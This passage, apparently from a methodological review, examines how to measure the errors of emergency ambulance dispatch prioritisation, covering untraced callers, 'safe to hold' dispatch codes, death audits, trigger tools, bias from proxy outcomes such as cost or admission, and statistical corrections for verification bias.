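The 2.5% figure assumes that a is zero, so it is the lowest value that fits the data. The 10.5% figure assumes that untraced callers were admitted to hospital as often as traced ones, so it is an estimate and the true rate could be higher. If a fifth of the untraced callers had been admitted, the rate would be 18%, and if all of them had, it would be 79%. A rate of 79% is implausible, but only outside knowledge or a stated assumption can rule it out. The same applies to deaths within three days, which the researchers put at between 0.06% and 0.24%.

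It is hard to say whether untraced callers are healthier or sicker than the rest. In Sweden, 30% of the people whom nurses directed to non-emergency care had no valid personal number on record, compared with 9% of all callers. Spangler, Edmark and colleagues report that numbers were commonly missing because somebody else made the call, the patient had reduced mental status, or the dispatcher forgot to ask. A confused patient is more likely than most to have needed care, but a dispatcher's forgetfulness probably has little to do with how sick the patient was. The study excluded 787 of the 1,876 people because of missing numbers or for other reasons, such as being a child or having a miscategorised call.

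Marincowitz and colleagues included only the callers whom NHS Digital had traced, so they did not have to report a range. They studied 12,653 adults who called Yorkshire's ambulance service with suspected COVID-19 between April and June 2020. Under the protocol then in use, callers at the lowest of three levels were not sent an ambulance. The reference standard was death, or organ support in hospital, within 30 days.

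| | Death or organ support | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 1,335 | 9,320 |
| No ambulance | 70 | 1,930 |

The published counts, which the researchers rounded to the nearest five, give a miss rate of 5% and a low-priority need rate of 3.5%. Sending an ambulance to everyone would have taken about 2,000 (19%) more dispatches to reach the 70 people who were missed. Marincowitz and colleagues note that most emergency doctors accept a risk of 1% or less when they send home a patient with chest pain, though those doctors can examine the patient and order tests.

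Only about a third of the deaths and organ support came within 72 hours of the call. COVID-19 can worsen days after it starts, so some of the 70 may have been correctly ranked at the time and become seriously ill later. Others may have been receiving palliative care, which would have made an ambulance inappropriate. The 3.5% figure could therefore overstate need among the traced callers. It also excludes callers whom NHS Digital could not trace and people who had opted out of research, whose rate could be higher or lower.

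### Which calls can wait?

When ambulances run short, dispatchers need to know which calls can safely wait. Levy, Crowe and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions*, using 1,715,612 responses by eight US ambulance systems. All eight used the Medical Priority Dispatch System, whose codes combine a numbered complaint with a level from OMEGA to ECHO.

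Medical directors from the eight systems voted on which crew treatments and which hospital diagnoses or outcomes were "time-critical", meaning roughly that the patient needed help within minutes. Levy and colleagues then classed a code as "safe to hold in queue" if crews gave time-critical treatment in fewer than 1% of responses and hospitals recorded a time-critical outcome for fewer than 5% of patients. They classed it as "unsafe to hold" if either rate was above 10%.

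The levels broadly matched the urgency of patients' conditions. Crews gave time-critical treatment in 1% of OMEGA responses and 38% of ECHO responses, and the share of patients with time-critical hospital outcomes rose from 3% to 31% across the levels. Of the 162 codes with enough calls to analyse, 30 were safe to hold and covered 8% of responses, while 72 were unsafe and covered 52%. The unsafe group included seven ALPHA codes and three OMEGA codes, the two levels a busy dispatcher would be most inclined to delay. Several concerned allergic reactions or heart problems. Others were transfers between healthcare facilities, some of which Levy and colleagues think could wait if the first facility can treat the patient in the meantime.

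Hospital outcomes were available for 543,883 patients, which is 44% of those whom crews took to hospital and 32% of all responses. Some hospitals did not send outcomes back, some joined the data exchange partway through, and some ambulance records had too little information to be matched. Levy and colleagues cite earlier work that found no meaningful differences between patients with and without hospital outcomes, which is some reassurance about transported patients. But people whom crews left at home have no hospital outcome in this data. The published figures imply that hospital outcomes existed for about 20% of OMEGA responses, compared with 37% at the CHARLIE level.

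Some verdicts therefore depend on very few people. Dividing the number of time-critical hospital outcomes by the published percentage gives the number of patients each verdict is based on.

| Code | Responses | Taken to hospital | Hospital outcome known | Time-critical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 OMEGA, allergic reaction | 649 | 497 | 74 | 13 (17.6%) |
| 09 OMEGA, cardiac arrest or death | 745 | 27 | 15 | 7 (46.7%) |
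| 21 OMEGA, bleeding | 362 | 202 | 33 | 4 (12.1%) |
| 46 ALPHA, scheduled transfer | 36,701 | 35,626 | 153 | 20 (13.1%) |

The 09 OMEGA code was judged unsafe only because of its hospital rate, which was 46.7%, or seven events in 15 patients. Crews gave time-critical treatment in 6.2% of its responses, which is under the 10% limit. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the high hospital rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 73%. But crews took only 27 of the 745 patients to hospital, probably because most of the others were already dead. The hospital rate therefore describes the unusual patients whom a crew found alive and transported, and a dispatcher deciding whether to hold the next 09 OMEGA call can't tell whether the patient is one of them.

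With three time-critical outcomes instead of four, OMEGA-level bleeding would have had a rate of 9% and the code would no longer have counted as unsafe. Scheduled transfers are by far the largest group in the table, but hospitals returned outcomes for fewer than one in 200 of those patients.

The list of higher-level codes that Levy and colleagues found safe to hold also has a problem with its denominator. A footnote gives the denominator for hospital outcomes as transported patients with a known diagnosis, but the percentages match the counts only if the denominator is all responses. For abdominal pain at the BRAVO level, for example, 36 time-critical outcomes among 1,420 responses give the published 2.5%. This assumes that nobody without a hospital outcome had a time-critical condition. If hospitals had returned outcomes for 44% of the 1,265 transported patients, the average for the whole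 study, the rate would be about 6.5% and the code would fail the 5% test. The rate for the larger group with abdominal pain at the CHARLIE level would rise from 1.2% to about 2.9% and still pass. The mistake may affect only the printed table and not the classification.

A type of call can look even safer when a study has no hospital data. Abramson, Sanko and colleagues (2019) reviewed 33,267 calls in Los Angeles about abdominal pain in patients who were awake and breathing normally. Seven patients (0.021%) needed resuscitation, defibrillation or help with their airway before reaching hospital. They concluded that sending a basic ambulance alone appears safe. But someone with internal bleeding may need surgery soon without needing any of these treatments in the ambulance. In the same study, 240 patients had low blood pressure when the crew arrived. In Levy and colleagues' data on abdominal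 pain at the CHARLIE level, hospitals recorded 232 time-critical outcomes, while crews gave time-critical treatment to 147 patients.

Neither study measured the effect of waiting. In Los Angeles the average response took about seven minutes, and Levy and colleagues did not compare patients who waited with patients who did not. They use "safe to hold" to mean that few patients with the code turned out to be in need.

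### Deaths on the day of the call

Denmark's registers make it possible to look for deaths among nearly all deprioritised callers. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (2014) covered 94,488 people in three of the country's five regions who called the emergency number during an 18-month period and were not assigned an ambulance with lights and sirens. According to population registers, 152 of them, or 0.16%, died on the same day.

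A panel of anaesthesiologists with experience in ambulance care then read the patients' charts and listened to recordings of the calls. For each death, they judged whether it could have been prevented if the dispatcher had treated the call as highly urgent. They classified no deaths as definitely preventable and 18 (0.02% of callers) as potentially preventable. In 13 of the 18 cases, the call-taker had not used the dispatch protocol or had used it incorrectly. The other five are the most informative for validating the protocol, because it may have ranked these patients too low even when the call-taker followed it.

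The panel judged whether waiting caused harm, not whether the caller needed an ambulance, so the death of someone with a catastrophic bleed whom no ambulance could have saved counts as non-preventable. Some of the other 134 deaths may therefore have been misses. Many were perhaps expected deaths, for which nobody would have wanted an emergency response. In the English data, Coster and colleagues removed 312 deaths associated with end-of-life care, more than twice the 129 other deaths within three days.

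A count of deaths also leaves out people who survived but were harmed, such as a stroke patient who reached hospital too late for treatment. A follow-up in Gothenburg gives some idea of how many there could be. Magnusson, Herlitz and Axelsson (2020), in *Patient characteristics, triage utilisation, level of care, and outcomes*, followed 1,312 patients whom ambulance crews had assessed and not taken to hospital. Within 72 hours, 126 had gone to an emergency department, and 12 had a time-critical diagnosis, which included heart attack, stroke and sepsis. Only two of the 126 died within a week, so a count of deaths in that week would have missed at least ten of the 12.

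Follow-up based only on hospital diagnoses can also miss deaths. Sixteen of the 1,312 patients died within a week, and 14 of those had not gone to an emergency department within 72 hours. Some may already have been close to death when the crew visited. None of the 14 could be among the 12 time-critical diagnoses, because those come from hospital visits, so hospital diagnoses alone would have recorded these people as having no further problem.

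Counting deaths on the same date also gives callers unequal follow-up. Someone who calls at one in the morning has 23 hours in which a death would count, and someone who calls at eleven at night has one hour. Denmark's civil register contains the date of death but no time, so the researchers behind *A classification system for identifying patients dead on ambulance arrival* included deaths on the following date as well. Nor can a register search find callers without a registration number. In North Denmark, the number was missing for 8.7% of emergency calls, according to *Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?*

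According to the audit's breakdown by complaint, call-takers had recorded 66 of the 152 deaths under "unclear problem" and 30 under difficulty in breathing. The breakdown covers only people who died, so it can't show whether vague calls were more dangerous. The risk for a caller with an unclear problem also depends on how many of the 94,488 callers had that label.

### Looking for errors among the survivors

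Reviewing charts and recordings for every deprioritised caller would take far too long. Hospitals narrow this kind of search with the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers scan records for triggers, which are patterns that often accompany an error, and then examine only the flagged cases in depth. Spangler, Edmark and colleagues found no published triggers for dispatch, so they tested some on the 1,089 Swedish adults they could trace among those nurses had directed to non-emergency care.

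The first trigger for review was a visit to an emergency department within seven days, which 24% of the patients made. Two senior nurses read the hospital records and noted whether the visit concerned the original problem, whether the patient received care beyond what a primary care clinic offers, and whether the patient was admitted to a ward. They passed 32 cases of possible harm and 48 that were hard to classify to a group that included both dispatch centres' medical directors. The group then read the hospital records and listened to the calls.

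The reviewers found six cases of avoidable harm. One patient with diverticulitis, an infection in the bowel, got antibiotics late, and several elderly patients waited too long for pain relief. A psychiatric patient who was unable to make decisions got no ambulance. On a standard severity scale, the reviewers rated one of the six as only a potential harm. Nobody had filed an incident report about any of the six, and the only patient who died within the week had been correctly ranked, so neither the official reporting system nor a death audit would have found these cases.

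All six patients had been admitted to hospital, five within 72 hours of the call and the other at 73 hours. Spangler, Edmark and colleagues therefore suggest that dispatch centres review only patients who are admitted within three days. This would cut the number of records to read more than tenfold compared with a random sample, and would probably still catch most of the harm. It is a good way to find cases to learn from, but it can't give a miss rate, because nobody reviews the patients who set off no trigger. The triggers were also not always clear-cut. When both nurses reviewed the same month of records, they agreed on whether a patient had received specialist care only 62.5% of the time.

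Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, have since built a national tool for Swedish ambulance care that also covers near misses and incidents without harm. Covering both would be useful for dispatch, where a wrong ranking often does no harm because the patient is lucky.

The Swedish review would also have missed patients in need to whom the decision support program itself gave a low priority, if the nurse had asked all the right questions. The reviewers counted a case as avoidable harm only if the nurse's interview had been inadequate, and they judged this partly by comparing the call with clinical guidelines, which the program encodes. They set aside patients whose deterioration the nurse could not reasonably have anticipated. All six patients they counted would have got an ambulance if the nurses had strictly followed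 the program, which they had not used in three cases and had overruled in the other three. Because of how the cases were selected, this is weaker evidence for the program than it appears.

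## Which measurable outcomes can stand in for need?

Reviewers can establish what a few dozen callers needed by reading charts and listening to recordings. Training a model on tens of thousands of calls requires an outcome that a computer can extract for every call. Ambulance services and hospitals record what staff did, such as admissions, drugs and bills, not what callers needed. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) similarly argues that medical decision-makers want to know what would happen under conditions that may never arise, while the labels used to train models record what happened under the conditions that did. Developers therefore train on a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that they use in place of need.

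### What each proxy picks up besides need

Choosing a different proxy for need can reverse the conclusion about how well a ranking works. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) published data on five candidate proxies for the same 38,203 patients in Uppsala, all taken to an emergency department by ambulance. "Critical care" means intensive care or death in hospital. The percentages show the share of patients at each dispatch priority who had each outcome.

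| Proxy outcome | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 51.9% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 49.2% | free beds, local rules, help at home |
| Critical care | 15.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | intensive care rules, decisions to limit treatment |
| Death within two days | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | age, terminal illness, success of treatment |
| Treatment or other action by the crew | 87.9% | 87.4% | 71.1% | 62.1% | crews' habits and protocols |
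| Lights-and-sirens transport to hospital | 38.7% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% | distance, traffic, the dispatcher's priority |

The nurses' priorities barely predicted admission but predicted lights-and-sirens transport very well. Patients at the top priority were about 18 times as likely to be transported that way as those at the bottom.

Hospital admission doesn't always reflect how dangerous a patient's condition was. A hospital may admit a frail 85-year-old who has nobody at home, and discharge a young man whose allergic reaction nearly killed him an hour earlier. Age also makes admission hard to interpret. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, underestimated how often older patients in Uppsala would be admitted. Either the hospital overestimated older patients' risk or the score underestimated it, and admission data can't show which.

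Intensive care is a stricter criterion, but each unit has its own threshold for admission, and doctors often decide against it for patients who are dying. Counting deaths misses the patients whom prompt treatment saved. Ambulance crews' actions depend on local custom. Crews gave oxygen to 17% of the Uppsala patients, apparently less than elsewhere, and where crews give it more freely, it is a weaker sign of how sick a patient is. A crew that set off with sirens may also be more likely to use them on the way to hospital, in which case the nurses' good result is partly due to the nurses' own decision.

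Costs and lengths of stay depend on people's circumstances and access to care as well as their need. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could help those with short predicted stays leave sooner. The model was never used, but it had learned that patients from poorer postcodes stay longer, so it would have directed help away from them.

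### A programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so commercial algorithms help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores, inputs and training target, along with the later health records of the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients it had scored. All were in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

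The algorithm was fair when judged by cost, the outcome it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were about as close at other scores. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

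The gap came from differences in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own behaviour.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the harm in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no model could have known in advance, so the increase does not measure the effect of choosing a better target. To estimate that effect, they trained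 three new models in the same way on different targets and examined the top 3% of patients under each.

| Training target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

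The Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last, while predictions of cost became modestly less accurate. The manufacturer then repeated the audit on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

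The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so the count may well understate the difference in health.

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that the same bias can arise wherever a model learns from a mismeasured proxy, and that it is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Lecture slides by Mullainathan (2021) explain why with an example from health care. At every level of health, Black patients use less care than white patients, so an accurate prediction of use is a biased prediction of health. More data or a better model won't help, because a perfect forecast of use would reproduce the whole gap between use and health. The usual checks won't reveal the problem because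 they compare predictions with use. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond health, for example to recommender systems that predict clicks as a proxy for what people like.

Whether an outcome is a suitable target depends on the institution's goal. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because the programme aimed partly to save money. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their scores to prepare beds for incoming patients, and admission is the right target for that purpose. But when a dispatcher uses the score to decide who waits, admission is an imperfect proxy for need.

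### Correcting for a proxy's errors

A yes-or-no proxy can be wrong in two ways. Its false positive rate, α, is the share of cases without need that have the proxy outcome. Its false negative rate, β, is the share of cases with need that don't have the proxy outcome.

Suppose that in the 10,000-call example hospitals admit 20% of callers without need (α = 0.2) and fail to admit 30% of callers with need (β = 0.3), whatever their rank. Among the 8,000 low-ranked calls, hospitals admit 140 of the 200 callers with need and 1,560 of the 7,800 without. They also admit 800 high-ranked callers. An analyst who treats admission as need would conclude that the system ranked 1,700 of 2,500 callers with need low, a miss rate of 68%, when the true rate is 20%.

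If the analyst knows α and β, the correction is simple algebra:

share with need = (share with the proxy − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the low-ranked calls this gives (0.2125 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.025, which is the correct low-priority need rate. But if the analyst believes α is 0.19, the estimate becomes 353 missed callers and a miss rate of 30%, and if the analyst believes it is 0.21, the estimate becomes 41 callers and 5%. The correction is this sensitive to α because nearly all the admissions in the low-ranked group are false positives, as they will be in any deprioritised group where need is rare.

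A proxy's error rates can also depend on the decision made about each case. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the cost proxy from the care-management study. Among patients outside the programme, its false positive rate was 37% and its false negative rate 39%. Among enrolled patients the rates were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending on people with the same need. Only 1.3% of the observations came from enrolled patients, so they had little effect on the rates for the whole population. Fast ambulance responses are far more common than enrolment was in that study, so a difference in error rates between fast and slow responses could matter a great deal.

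Guerdan and colleagues therefore give each decision its own α and β, and fit one model to predict outcomes under a slow response and another to predict them under a fast one. Outcomes under a fast response are missing for everyone who waited, and outcomes under a slow response are missing for everyone who didn't. Their method corrects for both these missing outcomes and the errors in the proxy.

The first changes the penalty (the "loss") that a model receives for each wrong prediction during training. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, a recorded admission adds 1.6 times the penalty for a case with need, minus 0.6 times the penalty for a case without. A recorded non-admission adds 1.4 times the penalty for a case without need, minus 0.4 times the penalty for a case with it. Hospitals admit 70% of callers with need, so the average over all those callers is exactly the penalty for a case with need.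 Likewise, the average over callers without need is exactly the penalty for a case without it. On average, the model therefore learns as if it had seen the true outcomes.

To fit the slow-response model, the second correction reweights the callers who waited. Types of caller who seldom had to wait count for more, so that the weighted group resembles all callers. This works only if every type of caller sometimes had to wait (overlap) and no unrecorded factor affected both who waited and what happened to them. Guerdan and colleagues consider the second condition harder to meet.

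They estimate α and β from what they call anchors. The proxy rate equals α among cases that certainly have no need, and 1 − β among cases that certainly have need. A known overall rate of need can replace either anchor. Such certainty is rare in dispatch. Even at OMEGA, the lowest dispatch level, Levy and colleagues found time-critical hospital outcomes in about 3% of patients. If the analyst in the 10,000-call example used a group with 3% need as the no-need anchor, the estimate of α would be 21.5%. That is higher than the admission rate among all low-ranked callers, so the formula would return a negative number of misses.

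Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the true outcomes. A model trained on those outcomes was right about 77% of the time. The corrected model reached 73–75% with the true α and β, and 65–69% with estimated rates. A model that ignored the proxy's errors beat the version with estimated rates in two of the five settings, including the one where α and β were equal. Equal error rates don't move the best cut-off between yes and no, so there was little to correct in that setting.

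Guerdan and colleagues then used data from Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid places, to which they deliberately added errors. The no-need anchor was sound, but the highest predicted risk of the chronic condition they were predicting was only about 85%, so nobody was certain to have it. Estimates that relied on a certain-need anchor were very inaccurate. They could discover this only because they had the true outcomes, which a dispatch service would lack.

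### More inputs, worse ranking

Developers usually give a model every available input, assuming that useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that an extra input can do harm when the training target is a proxy. In their main example, arrest is the proxy for crime. If two people have identical arrest records, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Adding neighbourhood as an input correctly raises that person's predicted chance of another arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, their predicted chance of another crime should fall, but it rises too because the model uses arrest as a proxy for crime.

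Their theorem compares a model that uses inputs X with one that uses X and extra inputs Z, both of which predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. Measured against the true outcome, the larger model's mean squared error exceeds the smaller one's by

E[V] − 2 × E[C]

where E means the average over all cases. V is the variance of the larger model's predictions among cases with the same X, and C is the covariance of those predictions with the true outcome among the same cases. V is never negative. If the extra inputs move predictions in the wrong direction, C is negative and the larger model is worse. It is also worse if they move predictions in the right direction but E[C] is less than half of E[V]. When the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the extra inputs do help.

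Distance to hospital might be such an input in dispatch. Suppose crews take people to hospital more readily when it is close by. Among callers with the same symptoms, those living nearby would then be admitted more often without being in greater need, and a model given the distance would predict admission better but need worse. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues included distance to the nearest emergency department, and it was among the more useful inputs to their models with ambulance data. Distance may also help predict need, if people far from a hospital call only when they are very ill. We can't tell from admission records which effect is larger.

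Some published models include predictors that mark people who use a lot of health care but that are irrelevant to the condition itself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data, which contains health as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A developer with only cost data could not have made this comparison. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the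 true outcome for a subset of cases, because even a subset too small for training can guide the choice of inputs.

### Averaging several proxies

Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues trained separate models for admission, critical care and death within two days, put the three sets of predictions on a common scale and averaged them. They argue that each outcome has its own distortions, such as a hospital's admission habits, and that the same distortion is unlikely to affect all three models. The average should therefore be a less biased measure of risk than any single prediction.

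The models were trained on 24,608 patients from 2016–2017 and tested on 13,595 from 2018. The figures are concordance indexes, also called AUROCs.

| Outcome | Nurses' priority | NEWS | Average score, call data | Average score, ambulance data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

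The score from call data beat the nurses' priorities on every outcome, although the nurses were at some disadvantage because their four priority levels produce many ties. But the table can't test the argument about bias, because the models learned to predict the same outcomes that appear in it. A distortion common to all three outcomes would raise the scores in the last two columns.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the biases are. If k proxies have biases of equal variance s² and the correlation between any two of them is r, the variance of the average bias is

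s² × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

If the three biases are unrelated, the variance falls to a third of s². If they have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to two thirds of s², and if they are identical, it doesn't fall at all.

The three Swedish outcomes overlap a good deal. Deaths in hospital made up most of the critical care events, so a patient who was admitted and died the next day counts in all three. Old age and terminal illness raise all of them. All three are low for someone whose emergency the crew resolves at the scene or on the way, such as a patient with a severe allergic reaction. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues give this example and recommend different outcomes for measuring the need for an ambulance. Their main findings held when they tried other weights for the three models, but reweighting cannot remove an error that all three outcomes share.

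### Checking against a different outcome

A practical test is to judge the model on an outcome that it was not trained to predict and that the patient's priority did not affect. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing a cost score with blood test results, after checking that the programme itself had little effect on those results.

The Uppsala data allow a similar check, because the researchers also regrouped the 2018 patients as if the score from call data had set their priorities, keeping the same number of patients at each level. In the lowest-priority group, the share of patients receiving critical care would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.0%, but critical care is one of the outcomes the model was trained to predict. Vital signs are not a training target, and crews usually take them before giving much treatment. The average NEWS value would have fallen from 2.33 to 1.55 in the lowest-priority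 group and risen from 5.64 to 7.22 in the highest. This is the study's best evidence that the model identifies sick patients, although vital signs can change during the wait.

By contrast, the crews' actions favour the nurses' ranking. Of the 1,353 patients the nurses ranked lowest, 23 went to hospital with lights and sirens. The model's lowest group would have included about 80 such patients. Some of them may have had sirens only because a nurse had given them a high priority, so this outcome fails the second half of the test. Others may have had allergic reactions or similar emergencies that hospital outcomes miss. A researcher would have to read the records to tell the two groups apart.

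Conditions that existed before the call but come to light later are promising stand-ins for need, because the ranking cannot have caused them. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) uses stroke in this way, since later evidence can reveal a stroke that the first doctor misdiagnosed. In Florida, doctors were about twice as likely to miss strokes in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. First-visit diagnoses alone would have hidden those misses. A dispatch service could check its low-ranked calls in the same way, though it would still overlook people whose strokes no doctor ever identified.

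## Can a model be tested only on the cases that were followed up?

Even with a good reference standard, the simplest test of a ranking uses only the calls whose outcomes are known. In the 10,000-call example, where follow-up reached 90% of high-ranked calls and 10% of low-ranked ones regardless of need, an analyst would have these records:

| | Need | No need | Outcome known | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
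| Ranked high | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Ranked low | 20 | 780 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 740 | 1,860 | 2,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 740 callers known to have had need, the system ranked 720 high, so its apparent sensitivity is 97.3%, while its true sensitivity is 80%. Its apparent specificity is 41.9% (780 of 1,860), while its true specificity is 86.7%. A manager with only these records would think the system hardly ever misses an emergency but sends a fast ambulance to most callers who don't need one.

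This error is called verification bias, and its size depends on how much more often high-ranked cases are followed up, which here is nine times as often. Among all callers with need, four rank high for every one who ranks low, but in the records the ratio is 36 to one, so sensitivity looks too high. Among all callers without need, 6.5 rank low for every one who ranks high, but in the records the ratio is 0.72 to one, so specificity looks too low.

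The predictive values in the records are correct, with need in 40% of high-ranked calls and 2.5% of low-ranked calls, as in the full table. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) explains that this holds whenever follow-up depends only on the test result, because predictive values are calculated separately for each result. An analyst with such records can therefore trust the low-priority need rate but not the miss rate.

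### Scaling each group back up

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. The analyst multiplies the number of calls in each group by the share of followed-up callers in that group who had need. The high-ranked group gives 2,000 × 720/1,800 = 800 callers with need, and the low-ranked group gives 8,000 × 20/800 = 200. Sensitivity is then 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The same steps give 1,200 callers without need in the high-ranked group and 7,800 in the low-ranked group, so specificity is 7,800 of 9,000, or 86.7%.

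The correction can make a big difference to real results. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analyse data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 went on to have angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries that served as the reference standard. Among those 471, the scan had flagged 195 of the 200 patients with coronary artery disease, a sensitivity of 97.5%. The correction lowered sensitivity to 81.9% and raised specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%.

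Begg and Greenes assumed that within each group follow-up does not depend on need. Suppose instead that the service learns the outcomes of 90% of callers with need and 10% of callers without, whatever their rank. This could happen if most outcomes came to light because callers got worse and rang again. The records would then contain 720 high-ranked and 180 low-ranked callers with need, so the uncorrected sensitivity would be right, at 80%. But need would appear in 180 of the 960 low-ranked calls with a known outcome, or 19%, when the true rate is 2.5%. The correction would apply the 19% rate to all low-ranked calls, giving an estimate of 1,500 missed callers and a sensitivity of 53%. The analyst could not tell from the records that the correction had made the estimate worse.

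A chest pain study that Alonzo re-analyses may have this problem. Of 487 emergency patients, 80 had an abnormal stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Doctors ordered angiography for 50 of those 80, but for only 28 of the 407 patients with a normal scan. Correcting for this difference lowered the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%. The drop is so large because 15 of the 28 turned out to have diseased arteries, and the method assumes the same rate in the 379 patients with a normal scan who had no angiography. That would mean 59% of all the patients had diseased arteries. More likely, doctors picked those 28 because something else about them was worrying, in which case 24.0% is too low.

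Some methods allow the chance of follow-up to depend directly on whether a patient has the disease. Arifin and Yusof fitted one to the heart scan data and got a sensitivity of 71.2% instead of 81.9%. The estimate relies on the assumed form of the model, because the disease status of the 2,217 patients without angiography is unknown.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction is imprecise if follow-up finds few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 400 with a normal image, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and five of those have cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 57%, but it would have been 87% if the biopsies had found one cancer instead of five. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had follow-up and the true AUROC was 0.75.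 The corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people with complete follow-up.

A corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on one missed case. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 122 women who had the reference examination. The study found no missed cases, but a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

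The 10,000-call example gives a more precise estimate because it has 800 low-ranked calls with outcomes. Even so, chance could easily produce 12 or 28 callers with need among them instead of 20, which would change the corrected sensitivity to about 87% or 74%. Better prioritisation systems leave fewer emergencies in the low-ranked group, so measuring their miss rates takes more follow-up.

### Weighting by the chance of follow-up

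Follow-up usually depends on more than rank. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 low-ranked callers are over 75 and 120 of them are in need, while the other 80 callers in need are among the 6,000 younger ones. Older people appear in hospital records more often, so the service learns the outcomes of 25% of the older callers and 5% of the younger ones.

| Low-ranked callers | All | Need | Outcome known | Need found | Weight |
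|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 2,000 | 120 | 500 | 30 | 4 |
| 75 or under | 6,000 | 80 | 300 | 4 | 20 |

Scaling up the whole group at once would give 8,000 × 34/800 = 340 missed callers and a sensitivity of 70%. Inverse probability weighting instead weights each followed-up case by one divided by its chance of follow-up, so each older caller with an outcome counts as four and each younger one as 20. This gives the correct estimate of 30 × 4 + 4 × 20 = 200 missed callers.

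The analyst can read the chances of follow-up off a table when there are only two age bands, but needs a model to predict them when there are dozens of features. The analyst can check this model on every call, because the service always knows whether it has an outcome. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI that reads prostate scans, specifies this method because men with low radiologist scores are less likely to have a biopsy. Biopsies also miss some significant cancers, and weighting the men who had one cannot correct for that.

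An organisation knows each case's exact chance of follow-up if it sets that chance itself. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose that clinicians review the chart of every patient an algorithm flags and of a random sample of the others. This design requires no assumptions about why some patients were reviewed and others were not.

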